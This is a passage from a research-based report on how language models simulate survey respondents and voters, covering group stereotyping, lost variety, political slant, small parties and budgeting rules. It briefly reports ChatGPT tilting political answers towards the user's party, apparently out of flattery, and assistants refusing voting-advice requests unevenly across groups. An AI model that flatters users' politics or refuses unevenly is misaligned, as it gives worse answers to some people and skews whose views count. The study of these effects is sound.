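The stereotyping index is the model's η² minus the human one, so a positive number means that a characteristic explains more of the variation in the model's answers than in real people's. The index was positive for every model in both surveys. In one extreme case, political views explained about 10% of the real variation in opinions on gender roles, but 60% to 69% of the variation in the models' answers. In another, they explained 1.5% of the real variation in confidence in banks, but as much as 67% in the models' answers. The proportion of real Americans with a great deal of confidence in banks ranged only from 13% to 24% across seven political categories.

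Chen and colleagues also examined what would happen if someone used these answers to choose which group to target. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the gap between the most and least favourable groups was typically 2.3 times too wide on the American questions and 2.5 times too wide on the international ones. The model chose the wrong group as the most favourable in 50% of cases on the American questions and 72% on the international ones. In one case, people with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points on whether the government should provide for everyone, but the model's answers showed a gap of 74 points.

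The researchers calculated the human results from the full surveys but the models' results from only about 100 respondents per question, and groups in a sample that small can look different by chance. Even if seven groups had the same mix of opinions, group membership would appear to explain about 6% of the variation among 100 people. The median stereotyping index on the American questions was between 3 and 10 percentage points, so chance may account for part of it, but not for a rise from 1.5% to 67%.

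Larger models were no better. On the American questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a higher median index than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Asking the models for the probability of each answer instead of a single answer brought the overall mix of opinions close to the real one, but they still exaggerated how much group membership mattered.

The newest evidence also shows both distortions. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, tested two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-26B, on three American surveys, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol on one of them. In all seven comparisons, the simulated gap between Democrats and Republicans was 1.4 to 2.2 times its real size, while the standard deviation within each party was only 41% to 91% of the real one.

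GPT-6.1-Sol, which the researchers ran in October 2026, was the most extreme on both counts. Its party gap was 2.2 times as wide as the real one, and its within-party spread was 41% of the real one. If party explained 10% of the variation among real people, widening the gap that much would raise the figure to about 36%, and shrinking the spread that much would raise it to about 40%. Doing both would raise it to about 77%, which is close to the 7.6-fold increase that Bang and colleagues report for this model. GPT-6.1-Sol had to answer all the questions for each person at once and used little reasoning, so the comparison with the open models is not exact. Still, these results don't suggest that the problem disappears as models improve.

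### Do models flatten groups or exaggerate them?

Chen and colleagues present their result as the opposite of a common worry, that models "flatten" minorities. The best-known version of that worry is *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024). Chen and colleagues use "flatten" to mean erasing the differences between groups, while Wang and colleagues use it to mean erasing the differences between members of the same group. A model that stereotypes can easily preserve the differences between groups while erasing those within them, so the two papers need not contradict each other.

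Wang and colleagues compared answers from four language models with those of 3,200 people from 16 groups defined by race, gender, age or disability. The models were GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models, all from 2023. The models answered open questions, such as what it is like to be a woman in American society or what the person thinks about immigration, 100 times for each group. By nearly every measure, their answers varied less than those of real members of the group. When the researchers sorted the answers on a five-point scale, those from the two OpenAI models typically fell on only three points.

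When models answered as non-binary people, the answers often focused on others ignoring the speaker's pronouns, as if all non-binary people had the same experience. One real participant explained that they used both "he" and "they", and another described disputes over who counts as non-binary. Mansbridge wanted groups to have several representatives to voice internal disagreements like these. The researchers add that losing this variety does more harm to groups with a long history of one-dimensional portrayals, such as Black people.

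The study also found that models can describe a group as outsiders see it. The researchers asked some participants to answer as members of a group they did not belong to, then compared the models' answers with those of these outsiders and those of actual members. On the question about life in American society, the models' answers were closer to the outsiders' in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 of 24 for people with impaired vision and 16 of 24 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it talked about not being able to see the crowds at the border.

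The way people mention identity in writing helps to explain why models exaggerate differences. People rarely mention their gender or eyesight when they write about immigration. Text that does mention a person's identity is often about that identity, and people outside the group may have written it. A model that learns from such text will tend to treat the label as the reason for the opinion. Giving the model a typically Black name instead of the words "Black man" often brought its answers closer to those of Black participants.

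Wang and colleagues' explanation for the lost variety is less convincing. They argue that training rewards a model for producing the most likely text, which discourages a range of answers. But the usual training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the word that came next, and its average is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real proportions. If 70% of texts continue one way and 30% another, a model that predicts those proportions has an average penalty of 0.61, while one that gives the more common continuation a probability of 99% has an average penalty of 1.39.

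The later stage of training, in which developers reward answers that people like, seems a more likely cause, because it can favor one popular answer over the range of answers people actually give. Wang and colleagues suspect this is why the OpenAI models' answers were especially uniform. But it can't be the only cause, because one of the open models was trained on data without moralising answers, and its answers also varied less than people's.

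Other studies support the view that a model can be accurate about groups but not about the people in them. The model in *AI-Augmented Surveys* (2023), which had extra training on survey data, reproduced the differences between groups well, particularly for politics and education, but understated the variety within most groups. Part of this may be because the researchers rounded each prediction to yes or no before measuring variety, which can erase dissent just as a majority vote over runs can. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) found that models consistently overestimate how common a subgroup's main opinion is, often by a lot.

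The stereotypes tend to get the direction of a difference between groups right but its size wrong. Women, for example, are somewhat more Democratic than men. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026) registered its predictions before surveying real people. Its simulated respondents agreed with each other too much, but for three of the four characteristics tested, they correctly predicted which questions would divide groups and in which direction.

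Evidence is mixed on whether models exaggerate differences between countries. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (May 2026), Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues asked Gemma-4-31B to answer as the average person from each of ten countries. Its answers moved towards each country's real position but stopped short of it, because they stayed too close to Western values. The model therefore understated differences between countries, whereas Chen and colleagues found that country explained too much of the variation.

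A model can shrink the gap between groups and still make group membership look more important than it is. Suppose that the averages in two equally large countries are 4 and 6 on a ten-point scale, with a standard deviation of 2 inside each. The between-group variance is 1 and the within-group variance is 4, so country explains 20% of the total variance (η² = 0.20). If a model puts the averages at 4.5 and 5.5 and the standard deviation at 0.5, both variances are 0.25, and country explains 50%, even though the gap has halved. A high η² therefore shows that a model makes people too predictable from their group, but researchers have to measure the gap itself to find out whether the model places the groups too far apart.

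### Putting the variety back

The simplest way to make answers more varied is to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. But the variety this adds is unlike the disagreement among real people, which usually lasts from one week to the next. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4 began to write nonsense before its answers became as diverse as people's. Bang and colleagues tested higher temperatures on multiple-choice answers, along with longer life stories and instructions to avoid stereotypes. These changes made Qwen's simulated people less rigidly partisan, but mostly by making them less consistent. When asked the same questions twice, the simulated people were only 33% to 59% as consistent as real people asked ten days apart.

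Raising the temperature has another drawback. On a scale, it moves probability away from the most likely answer in all directions, which pulls the average towards the middle. Abels and colleagues developed a method that restores the variety but keeps the average. If the model gives probability pₖ to answer k, whose value on the scale is rₖ, the new probability is proportional to

pₖ^(1/T) × e^(β × rₖ)

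The temperature T spreads the answers out, and β then weights them towards one end of the scale to restore the original average. The table shows an example with five possible answers and T = 2.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probabilities | 1% | 1% | 4% | 90% | 4% | 3.95 |
| Higher temperature only | 6% | 6% | 13% | 61% | 13% | 3.68 |
| Higher temperature and tilt | 2% | 3% | 10% | 65% | 19% | 3.95 |

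With the tilt, the standard deviation rises from 0.46 to 0.81 and the average stays the same. The researchers chose the temperature for each question using real answers to the other questions, so they did not need the answers they were predicting. In tests on twelve models, including GPT-5.4, the variety of the adjusted answers came much closer to that of real people in the ten countries.

In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), simulated answers varied less than real ones on every question, keeping on average less than a quarter of the real standard deviation. They came closest on homosexuality in Singapore, an openly contested subject there, where they kept about two-thirds. Models may reproduce disagreement best when people have argued about it in public. If so, disagreements within a small minority that get less public discussion would be among the first to be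 lost.

But the method of Abels and colleagues deliberately leaves the average alone, including any error in it. If a model makes less educated voters 10 points too conservative on a 100-point scale, the method will make their opinions more varied but still 10 points too conservative on average. It also can't help with a choice between two candidates, because the average already determines both probabilities and leaves nothing to adjust. It is more relevant to participatory budgets in which people rate projects or divide points among them.

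Bang and colleagues tried to simulate people who disagree with their party for lasting reasons. They gave each person a level of interest in politics, a set of values and some issues on which that person was more liberal or conservative than others with similar politics. People with little interest in politics got more of these differences, as research on real voters suggests they should. The researchers then adjusted the answers to match the real totals for each party.

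The new method worked better than the alternatives. The researchers measured error as how far the links between people's opinions on different issues were from the real ones. With Qwen on one survey, the new method had an error of 1.68 while keeping answers about as consistent as real people's. Other methods had errors of 2.24 to 2.54 when the researchers made their answers similarly consistent. Two samples of real people differed by 1.10. With GPT-6.1-Sol, the improvement was only partial.

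The method still assigns dissent at random. It can produce a realistic number of Democrats who want lower taxes, but it can't identify which real Democrats want them. The researchers matched the totals for parties, not for racial or educational groups, so a minority within a party could still be badly represented.

Even when a simulated population matches the answers to each question separately, it can miss combinations of views that real people hold. It can have the right number of supporters for gun rights and for abortion rights, for example, without including anyone who supports both, as a real person might. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) measured how well simulated people cover such combinations. Even after researchers corrected the totals for every question, the language models did worse than a standard statistical method that reproduces the answers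 to each question and the correlations between them.

Another kind of correction, which *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) calls statistical calibration, adjusts the averages. Researchers collect real answers from some of the people they emulate and use them to estimate the model's error. Suppose a model predicts that 40% of 10,000 less educated voters will vote Democratic. The researchers know the real votes of 500 of them, chosen at random, and the model's figure for those 500 is 10 points too low. They would then raise the estimate for the whole group to 50%.

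This correction can fix a group's total, but it doesn't show which individual predictions were wrong. For a group as small as the Native American voters in the 2020 ANES, the correction would also be as uncertain as the measured error.

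## Political slant and the voters of small parties

"Political bias" in a language model can mean three different faults. The model may lean to one side when someone asks for its own opinions. It may predict too many votes for one party when it emulates other people. Or it may match voters who have stated their views to the wrong party, for example by recommending a famous left-wing party to someone who agrees more with an obscure one.

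A model can have one of these faults without the others. A model that gives liberal opinions can still predict conservative votes correctly, just as a liberal pollster can run an accurate poll. And a model that refuses to give any opinion could still predict that every conservative voter would choose the same party.

### Opinions the model gives as its own

Much of the research on models' opinions builds on *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023), which compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of 60 groups of Americans on about 1,500 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys. The models further trained on human feedback came closest to liberal, well-educated people with high incomes, and one of them gave answers approving of Joe Biden more than 99% of the time. People over 65 and widowed people were among the groups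 the models matched worst. Telling a model to answer as a member of a group did not remove the mismatch. All nine models are now several generations old.

AI companies have since published tests of their own. In October 2025, OpenAI reported results from about 500 prompts, some neutral and some strongly partisan, on 100 topics. A grading model checked the answers for five faults, such as presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own or covering only one side of an issue. OpenAI found about 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models than in their predecessors, and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers to real users showed any bias.

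Anthropic's November 2025 test used 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair approaching the same topic from opposite political sides, to check whether a model gave both sides equally good help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 94% of pairs, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in 97%, GPT-5 in 89% and Meta's Llama 4 in 66%.

Both companies designed the tests that their own products did well on. An independent study, *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025), asked more than 10,000 Americans to rate answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On most of the questions, people thought nearly all the models leaned left, and both Democrats and Republicans saw this lean.

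Not every model has the same political slant. *Exporting Ideologies via AI?*, a 2025 working paper, found that some Chinese models still followed China's official positions after Japanese companies retrained them.

All these tests measure what a model writes about politics when it answers as itself, which limits what they show about emulated votes. Developers can train a model not to state political opinions, but it still has to choose an option when it fills in someone else's ballot.

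### How a default could reach other people's votes

If a profile says little about a person, the model has to fill the gap, and its own default is one thing it could use. As a rough illustration, suppose that the predicted share of a group's votes is a mixture of the real share and the default:

predicted share = w × real share + (1 − w) × default share

Here w lies between 0 and 1 and shows how far the profile guides the prediction. The group share error is then

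group share error = (1 − w) × |default share − real share|

The table shows three groups and a model whose default is 70% Democratic.

| Group | w | Real Democratic share | Predicted share | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed profiles, views far from the default | 0.8 | 30% | 38% | 8 points |
| Thin profiles, views far from the default | 0.5 | 30% | 50% | 20 points |
| Thin profiles, views close to the default | 0.5 | 66% | 68% | 2 points |

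In this illustration, the voters a model knows least about suffer most from its slant only if their views are also far from the model's default. A well-documented conservative group loses four times as much as a poorly documented group that agrees with the model.

Some evidence from earlier sections is consistent with this. The digital twins stayed close to GPT-4.1's default, and Fulay and colleagues' trustee models moved Republicans' votes towards the models' own opinions.

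Other evidence does not fit the idea that models mix every group's views with the same liberal default, which would shrink the differences between groups and push them all in one direction. The models that Qi and colleagues tested exaggerated the gender gap and made voters with little education too Republican, rather than too Democratic. Where those models lacked information about a group, they seem to have used stereotypes of that group rather than a shared default.

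### A third of a million simulated voters

*General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, October 2026) reports the largest recent test of predicted votes. The paper is about models that choose between fixed options without writing any text. The researchers simulated the 2024 US presidential election with about 330,000 voters modelled on real social media users. Each profile gave the voter's state, five demographic facts and some recent posts. An early version of the researchers' own model, SII-Decision-27B, estimated the probability that the voter would choose Kamala Harris over Donald Trump. The researchers asked the model about each voter twice, once with each candidate listed first, and averaged the probabilities in each state.

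The model predicted the right winner in 47 of 51 contests (the 50 states and Washington, D.C.). Trump had won all four of the states it got wrong. An older version of the simulation, in which GPT-4o-mini wrote each vote, got 46 right, but its errors in the candidates' vote shares were about half as large. Two trial runs with Jev, a commercial decision model, also overstated Harris's share. The average overstatement across all these runs was between two and six points.

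Such a lean is easy to miss if one counts only the states called correctly, because most states are not close. It matters much more for the national total. Trump won the popular vote by about 1.5 points, so adding two points to Harris's share nationwide would have reversed the popular-vote result.

The errors in vote share were largest in states with few simulated voters, such as Wyoming and Alaska. Small samples are noisier, so this pattern may not support the claim about poorly documented voters. With one simulated voter for every 1,000 residents, Wyoming would have fewer than 600, and chance could easily shift its result by a few points. But chance would help Trump as often as Harris, so it can't explain why every wrong call favoured Harris.

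One Jev run simulated thousands of voters in every state and gave the model only demographic information. Again, every state it called wrongly was one that Trump had won. Liberal Republicans in that run crossed over to Harris about twice as often as conservative Democrats crossed over to Trump. If real voters who disagree with their party cross over at more equal rates, this imbalance would explain part of the lean, and it would mean that the model misrepresents liberal Republicans in particular, a minority within their party.

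The source of the lean is uncertain. It could come from the models' own defaults, from what people write online about each party's voters, or partly from the social media users whose profiles the researchers used. The simulation offered only two candidates, so it provides no evidence about people who voted for anyone else.

### Dutch parties that chatbots almost never suggest

Small parties matter far more in the Netherlands, where over a dozen of them sit in parliament and less than 1% of the vote is enough to win a seat. Before the October 2025 general election, the country's data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, compared four chatbots with Kieskompas and StemWijzer, two established websites that show people which parties share their views. It tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and a chatbot from the French company Mistral with 1,500 fictitious voter profiles, according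 to Al Jazeera's *Don’t ask AI for advice on how to vote, Dutch watchdog warns* (2025).

Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' press release *AP warns* (2025) reports that the chatbots' first choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in over 56% of cases, and in more than 80% for one chatbot. Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025) gives the split as 30% for the PVV and 25% for GroenLinks-PvdA. It says the chatbots recommended the PVV to voters who leaned towards any other party on the right, and GroenLinks-PvdA to those who leaned towards any other party on the left.

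The 56% figure shows a bias only if fewer than 56% of the profiles suited those two parties best. The chatbots also almost never suggested BBB, CDA, SGP or DENK, even when a profile exactly matched the party's positions, which is harder to explain without bias.

Three of these are small parties with distinctive supporters. BBB grew out of farmers' protests, the SGP represents strict Calvinists, and DENK draws much of its support from Muslims with Turkish or Moroccan roots. If software cast votes based on such matches, these voters would lose nearly all their representation, but overall accuracy would hardly change.

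Party size can't be the whole explanation. The chatbots seldom put the Christian democratic CDA or the centrist D66 first, although the CDA won 18 of the 150 seats that month and D66 won the most votes. But the PVV and GroenLinks-PvdA had been the two largest parties at the previous election, in 2023. The chatbots may have sorted voters into left and right and then named whichever party on that side was most prominent in their training text. If so, they would name a party that had recently grown as rarely as one that had always been small.

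Local parties leave even less text for a model to learn from. Ministerie van BZK's *Beantwoording Kamervragen Bikker* (2026), a memo from the Dutch interior ministry, mentions press reports about AI-generated voting guides for municipal elections. Some guides listed parties that did not exist, and some asked about issues that a town council does not control. The creator of one guide took it offline, saying it still had too many flaws.

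The risk also differs by age. The University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) describes a survey in which 17.2% of Dutch people aged 18 to 34 said they were likely to ask an AI for voting advice, compared with 5.9% of those aged 55 and over.

### Why Japanese left-wingers were sent to the Communists

A party's size mattered even less in Japan's general election of February 2026, where the models favoured one small party over other small parties. In *Why Do AI Models Tell Left-Wing Voters to Support the Communist Party?*, Miyazaki and Hall (2026) asked five model set-ups from OpenAI, Google and xAI, all with web search, to recommend one of eleven parties. Four used cheaper models from 2025 and one used GPT-4o Mini, from 2024.

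Over the last week of the campaign, the researchers sent 36,300 requests in Japanese. Each described a voter's gender, region and type of area. Most also included the voter's top policy concern and a left- or right-leaning opinion on it. The rest gave no opinion, so the researchers could measure how much each opinion changed the recommendation.

Stated opinions affected the recommendations far more than demographic facts did. An opinion could change a party's chance of being recommended by 50 to 98 points, but gender, the strongest demographic factor, changed it by at most 7. The small effect of gender contrasts with the exaggerated gender gaps in emulated American votes, which suggests that models rely less on stereotypes when they know what a voter thinks about a relevant issue. But recommending a party is a different task from predicting a vote, so the comparison is only suggestive.

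The table shows how much several left-leaning opinions raised the chance that a model would recommend the Japanese Communist Party (JCP), in percentage points.

| Voter's opinion | GPT-5 Mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Grok 4.1 Fast, web search only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban corporate donations | +85 | +88 | +98 |
| Be cautious about an espionage law | +67 | +85 | +91 |
| Keep the pacifist constitution | +66 | +37 | +97 |
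| Replace nuclear power | +28 | +32 | +91 |
| Allow married couples separate surnames | +48 | +44 | +28 |
| Accept more foreign workers | −7 | +6 | −1 |
| Abolish the consumption tax on food | −7 | +6 | −2 |

Other parties also fitted these voters. On every issue where the Japanese Communist Party (JCP) took a left-leaning position, at least one other party agreed with it, usually the Social Democrats and often Reiwa, a radical left party. Part of the effect could therefore come from how models break ties. If three parties fit a group of voters equally well, a fair method would send about a third of the voters to each, but a model that names only one party and always breaks the tie the same way would send them all to the same party. Even a very slight preference for the JCP could then produce a figure near 100%.

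Tie-breaking can't explain the results on China, though. The JCP told a newspaper that it neither supported nor opposed closer relations with China, while the Social Democrats supported them. Yet when a voter wanted better relations, the chance of a JCP recommendation rose by 60 percentage points with GPT-5 Mini and 42 with Gemini. The models appear to have relied on the party's left-wing reputation rather than its actual position.

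### The sources a model can read

Miyazaki and Hall attribute the pattern to the information that models can find. The Japanese Communist Party runs an open website with its own newspaper, *Akahata*, which looks much like commercial news. Japan's main newspapers have tried to block AI companies' software from their sites to protect their copyright. The party's site was among the sources that several models cited most, and models often labelled *Akahata* as news media when asked to classify it.

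This seems plausible, but web search can't be the only cause. In March 2026 the researchers repeated the experiment with and without search, and added four of the strongest models then available. Left-leaning opinions raised JCP recommendations by 39 to 60 points in these four models, and turning search off made little difference to three of them. GPT-5.4's figure went from 56 to 60 points, Grok 4.20's from 46 to 40 and Claude Opus 4.6's from 43 to 42. The fourth, Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused to answer almost every request without search. Among the older models, turning search off made the effect much weaker for GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash but not for the other two.

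The models' citations don't consistently match their results either. Grok 4.1 Fast relied mainly on national newspapers, yet it had some of the largest shifts towards the JCP. An open website could still have caused these shifts if the models had learned from it in training. Researchers would need to know what was in the training text to test this, but the companies do not disclose it.

Whatever the cause, the Japanese results change the claim about thin documentation. The Japanese Communist Party is also small, yet it gained at the expense of parties with similar views. A party's voters may be hurt because the party has less accessible text than its closest rivals, rather than because they are few.

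Voters who gave no opinion are the best test of what a model does when a profile contains little information. GPT-4o Mini and both versions of Grok recommended the governing Liberal Democrats, a conservative party, to these voters 41% to 50% of the time. The JCP's share was below 2% for four of the five set-ups and 7% for GPT-5 Mini. These models mostly chose the best-known party or declined to choose. If they had filled in the missing opinions with left-leaning defaults, they should have recommended left-wing parties.

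### Who gets no answer

The Dutch authority wants AI companies to stop their chatbots from giving voting advice, and some companies seem to be starting to do so. Researchers from the Open University of Catalonia and the firm Science4Insights sent 1,464 questions to six AI assistants before Spain's general election of November 2026. Catalan News' *AI chatbots avoid recommending a party ahead of Spanish general election* (2026) reports that the assistants recommended a party in only 10.2% of their answers. In another 7.7%, they ranked several options according to the user's priorities.

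The assistants differed widely in how often they named a party. Grok did so 40.6% of the time, and ChatGPT did so 14.3% of the time, down from more than 43% in January. Claude and Gemini did so less than 1% of the time. When the assistants did name parties, the governing Socialists received 23.6% of the recommendations, the left-wing alliance Sumar 16.1%, the conservative People's Party 15.7% and the far-right Vox 10.4%.

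The researchers asked questions such as which party handles immigration best, without describing a voter. The results therefore measure the assistants' own political slant, and can't show whether an assistant would match a supporter of a small party with the right party. They also show that a company can change its assistant's answers within months, so such findings may go out of date quickly.

Declining to answer avoids the Dutch problem, but it is neutral only if the model declines equally often for everyone. In Japan, GPT-5 Mini refused 21% of voters with right-leaning opinions and 16% of those with left-leaning ones. It refused 38% of voters who wanted fewer foreign workers. It also refused 55% of voters who gave no opinion, and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 66% of that group. People who are refused advice can look elsewhere, but if the model were casting their ballots, every refusal would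 be an abstention. People with restrictive views on immigration, or whose profiles contain little information, would then lose the most votes.

### Better representation or flattery?

These experiments all used invented voters or anonymous questions, but a chatbot may store a lot of information about its user. Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a preliminary report from Princeton University, examines what difference this memory makes. In the last days before the November 2026 US midterm elections, 160 people in five states with close Senate races asked ChatGPT political questions from their own accounts. A browser extension sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off.

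Two AI models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democrats) to +3 (favours the Republicans) without knowing which answers had used memory. Because ChatGPT's answers vary from one run to the next anyway, the researchers subtracted that ordinary variation:

memory effect = average gap between answers with and without memory − average gap between two answers with the same setting

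The effect was about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale, or 0.12 standard deviations. On average, memory moved answers 0.10 standard deviations towards the user's own party. Only two of the 576 answers to requests for voting advice contained outright endorsements, both with memory on. The slant came mostly from what the answers emphasised, and the researchers found no substantial difference in sources or tone.

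The raters could have a political slant, but a constant one would not affect these results. If a rater scored every answer half a point too far towards the Republicans, the difference between two answers would stay the same.

Whether the shift is good for users depends partly on the question. When someone says they care most about the cost of living and asks whom to vote for, a good adviser or stand-in should take that priority into account. But the effect of tariffs on the economy doesn't depend on who is asking. If ChatGPT gives Republicans a more favourable account of that effect than it gives Democrats, at least one group is getting a worse answer. Memory changed the slant most for questions about news, where there is least reason to tailor the answer, so flattery is the more likely explanation, although ChatGPT might also have been selecting the aspects of a story that mattered to the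 user.

When memory moves an answer towards the user's party, the effect on balance also depends on where the answer started. For one Republican in Ohio, who cared most about the price of prescription drugs, the rating went from −1.5 without memory to 0 with it, which removed a lean against that voter's side. For a Democrat in Michigan who cared most about protecting democracy, the rating went from 0 to −3, and the answer with memory recommended the Democratic candidate.

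ChatGPT's answers can shift towards a user's party without shifting towards that user's own views. A Democrat who wants tighter immigration controls would be worse represented if memory pushed the answers on immigration towards the party line. To separate representation from stereotyping, researchers could check which way the answers move on issues where users disagree with their party. With an average effect this small, they would probably need many more than 160 participants.

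### From advice to casting a vote

Tests of voting advice are most useful for finding parties that a model almost never suggests, even to people who share all their positions. If a chatbot has this fault with DENK, software that chose parties in the same way would almost never vote for DENK. Researchers can detect the fault without knowing how real people voted, so it is much easier to check than individual accuracy.

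Advice tests can't measure how accurately a model would vote for real people. The Dutch and Japanese profiles were invented, so there are no reported votes to compare with. People also often vote for a party other than the one closest to their views, because they consider leaders, past loyalties and which party has a chance of governing. A model could therefore match everyone perfectly on policy and still get many of their votes wrong. A model that recommends only large parties might get more votes right than its policy matching would suggest, because many voters choose large parties for tactical reasons.

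The profiles also contained unusually little information. A single opinion on corporate donations can't distinguish the Communists from the Social Democrats, though thirty opinions might. In a party election, a personal agent could ask its owner which party to support, which would remove most of the problem of matching voters to parties. It would still have to infer its owner's wishes on questions where party labels don't help, such as local projects or a long list of ballot measures.

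In Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* (2026), Andrew Hall, who co-wrote the Japanese study, distinguishes between giving models balanced sources and deciding how a model should turn a voter's values into political guidance. Better sources might have stopped models from sending voters who wanted closer ties with China to a party with no position on the matter. Developers would still have to decide what a model should do when three parties fit a voter equally well, and that choice can determine whether supporters of small parties are represented.

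## How voting rules absorb or pass on prediction errors

Counting a model's predicted votes by majority removes most of the effect of random errors, provided they are equally common in every group, but it does not correct systematic errors. Errors have less predictable effects under rules for dividing a budget, because one wrongly predicted vote can decide whether a small group can pay for the only project it wants.

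### Random and systematic errors in a majority count

Suppose candidate A really has 52% of the vote and a model gets a random 15% of votes wrong, which is about how often the models tested by Qi and colleagues were wrong about the 2020 election. By the formula given earlier, A's expected emulated share is 0.15 + 0.52 × 0.70, or 51.4%. The lead shrinks, but A is still ahead. Chance can move the result up or down from there, typically by

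√(e × (1 − e) ÷ N)

where e is the error rate and N is the number of voters. The table shows how often A still wins, if a coin toss settles ties.

| Voters | Typical effect of chance | A still wins |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 points | 65% of the time |
| 1,000 | 1.1 points | 89% of the time |
| 10,000 | 0.4 points | more than 99.9% of the time |

A larger electorate gives no such protection against systematic errors. If group i makes up a share wᵢ of the voters, and its emulated support for A is too high or too low by dᵢ points, then

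error in A's total = Σ wᵢ × dᵢ

This formula does not include the number of voters, so a 13-point error in a given group does as much damage among ten million voters as among a thousand.

If 48% of 700 majority voters and 60% of 300 minority voters support A, A gets 336 + 180 = 516 votes and wins with 51.6%. If a model predicts the minority's support as 47%, which is 13 points too low, A gets only 141 minority votes and 477 in total. A then loses with 47.7%, although the overall error is just 3.9 points. Underestimating the minority's support by 5.4 points would have been enough to change the winner.

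The model could be right about 96% of all voters and still predict the wrong winner, because it only has to misclassify 39 of A's minority supporters as opponents. The usual accuracy figures would do little to reveal this error. The minority also loses more than the majority does, since most of its members wanted A, while most of the majority wanted the candidate who now wins.

Random errors can also reverse the result of this election if they are more common in one group. Suppose the model gets 5% of the majority's votes wrong and 35% of the minority's, with no lean towards either candidate. The majority's emulated support for A stays close to 48%, but the minority's falls from 60% to 53%, and A's expected total is 49.6%. A was ahead because of the minority's votes, and the errors cancelled many of them out. Unequal accuracy can therefore reduce a group's influence even when the model has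 no political slant.

Native American voters are a small group, so the large error that Qi and colleagues found for them in 2020 moved Claude's overall total by only about 0.2 points. The error for men moved the total far more, although the opposite error for women offset part of it. Neither the error for Native American voters nor the one for men could have changed the winner in that sample, in which Joe Biden led by about 18 points, but an error like the one for men could change the winner of a close election.

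### Three ways to spend a budget

In participatory budgeting, the counting rule affects the result even when every prediction is correct. Three rules appear in most of the research, and a small example shows how they differ. Ten voters have a budget of 10 to spend on four projects, A, B, C and X. Each project costs 3, so the budget covers three of them. Seven voters approve A, B and C, and the other three approve only X.

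**Popularity-first funding** is the simplest rule and among the most common in practice.

1. Count the votes for each project.
2. Take the project with the most votes and fund it if enough money is left. Otherwise skip it.
3. Move on to the project with the next most votes, and continue to the end of the list.

A, B and C have seven votes each and X has three. The rule funds A, B and C for 9 units, and the three X voters get nothing. *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Cardinal Utilities* (Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron, 2020) describes the same problem in an imaginary city, Circleville, where everyone votes for projects in their own district. The largest district gets the whole $400,000, and the 280,000 people in the other three get nothing. Many cities respond by giving each district its own budget and vote. That protects the smaller districts, but it doesn't help people across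 the city who share an interest, such as cyclists or parents.

**The method of equal shares** protects such groups without dividing the city in advance. According to *Proportionality Degree in Participatory Budgeting* (2026), it is one of the most widely considered proportional rules in theory and practice.

1. Divide the budget equally among the voters. Each voter in the example gets 1 unit of virtual money.
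2. For each project, check whether its supporters can cover the cost with the money they have left. They split the cost as evenly as possible, and anyone who can't afford an equal part pays whatever remains.
3. Of the projects that pass this check, fund the one with the lowest payment per supporter.
4. Deduct the payments and repeat until no project's supporters can afford it.

In symbols, if supporter i has bᵢ left, the payment q for a project is the number that solves

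Σ min(bᵢ, q) = cost of the project

Seven voters can buy A for 3/7 of a unit each, or about 0.43, while three voters would each pay 1 unit for X. The rule therefore funds A first and then B. The seven voters then have 1 unit left between them, which is not enough for C. The three X voters still have their 3 units, which is exactly what X costs, so the winners are A, B and X.

This version tends to choose cheap projects because they need smaller payments. *Robustness of Participatory Budgeting Outcomes* (Boehmer, Faliszewski and colleagues, 2023) describes another version, already used in a real vote, which assumes that people value a project in proportion to its cost. It starts with the project that has the most supporters, whatever the price, as long as those supporters have enough money to pay for it. The two versions give the same result here because all four projects cost the same.

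**Phragmén's rule** is based on a method for electing committees that the Swedish mathematician Edvard Phragmén proposed in the 1890s. Voters start with no virtual money and receive it at a constant rate.

1. Pay every voter at the same steady rate, say 1 unit an hour.
2. As soon as a project's supporters have enough money between them, fund it and reset their accounts to zero.
3. Continue until the next project would exceed the budget.

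In the example, the seven voters buy A after 26 minutes and B after 51. The three X voters have 3 units after an hour and buy X. The seven would have enough for C after 77 minutes, but by then only 1 unit of the real budget is left, so the winners are again A, B and X.

Phragmén's rule can leave most of a budget unspent. In an example from Peters and colleagues, the budget is $200, and 100 voters all want a $200 project. One of them also wants a $1 project. The rule gives each voter $1 an hour, so after one hour that voter buys the $1 project. The remaining $199 can't pay for the project everyone wanted, so it goes unspent. Some versions of the rule skip a project that is too expensive and look for a cheaper one, but in this example there are none left.

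### One misread voter

Suppose a model gets nine of the ten ballots right but predicts that one of the three X voters approves only C. Under popularity-first funding, C then has eight votes instead of seven, and A, B and C still win.

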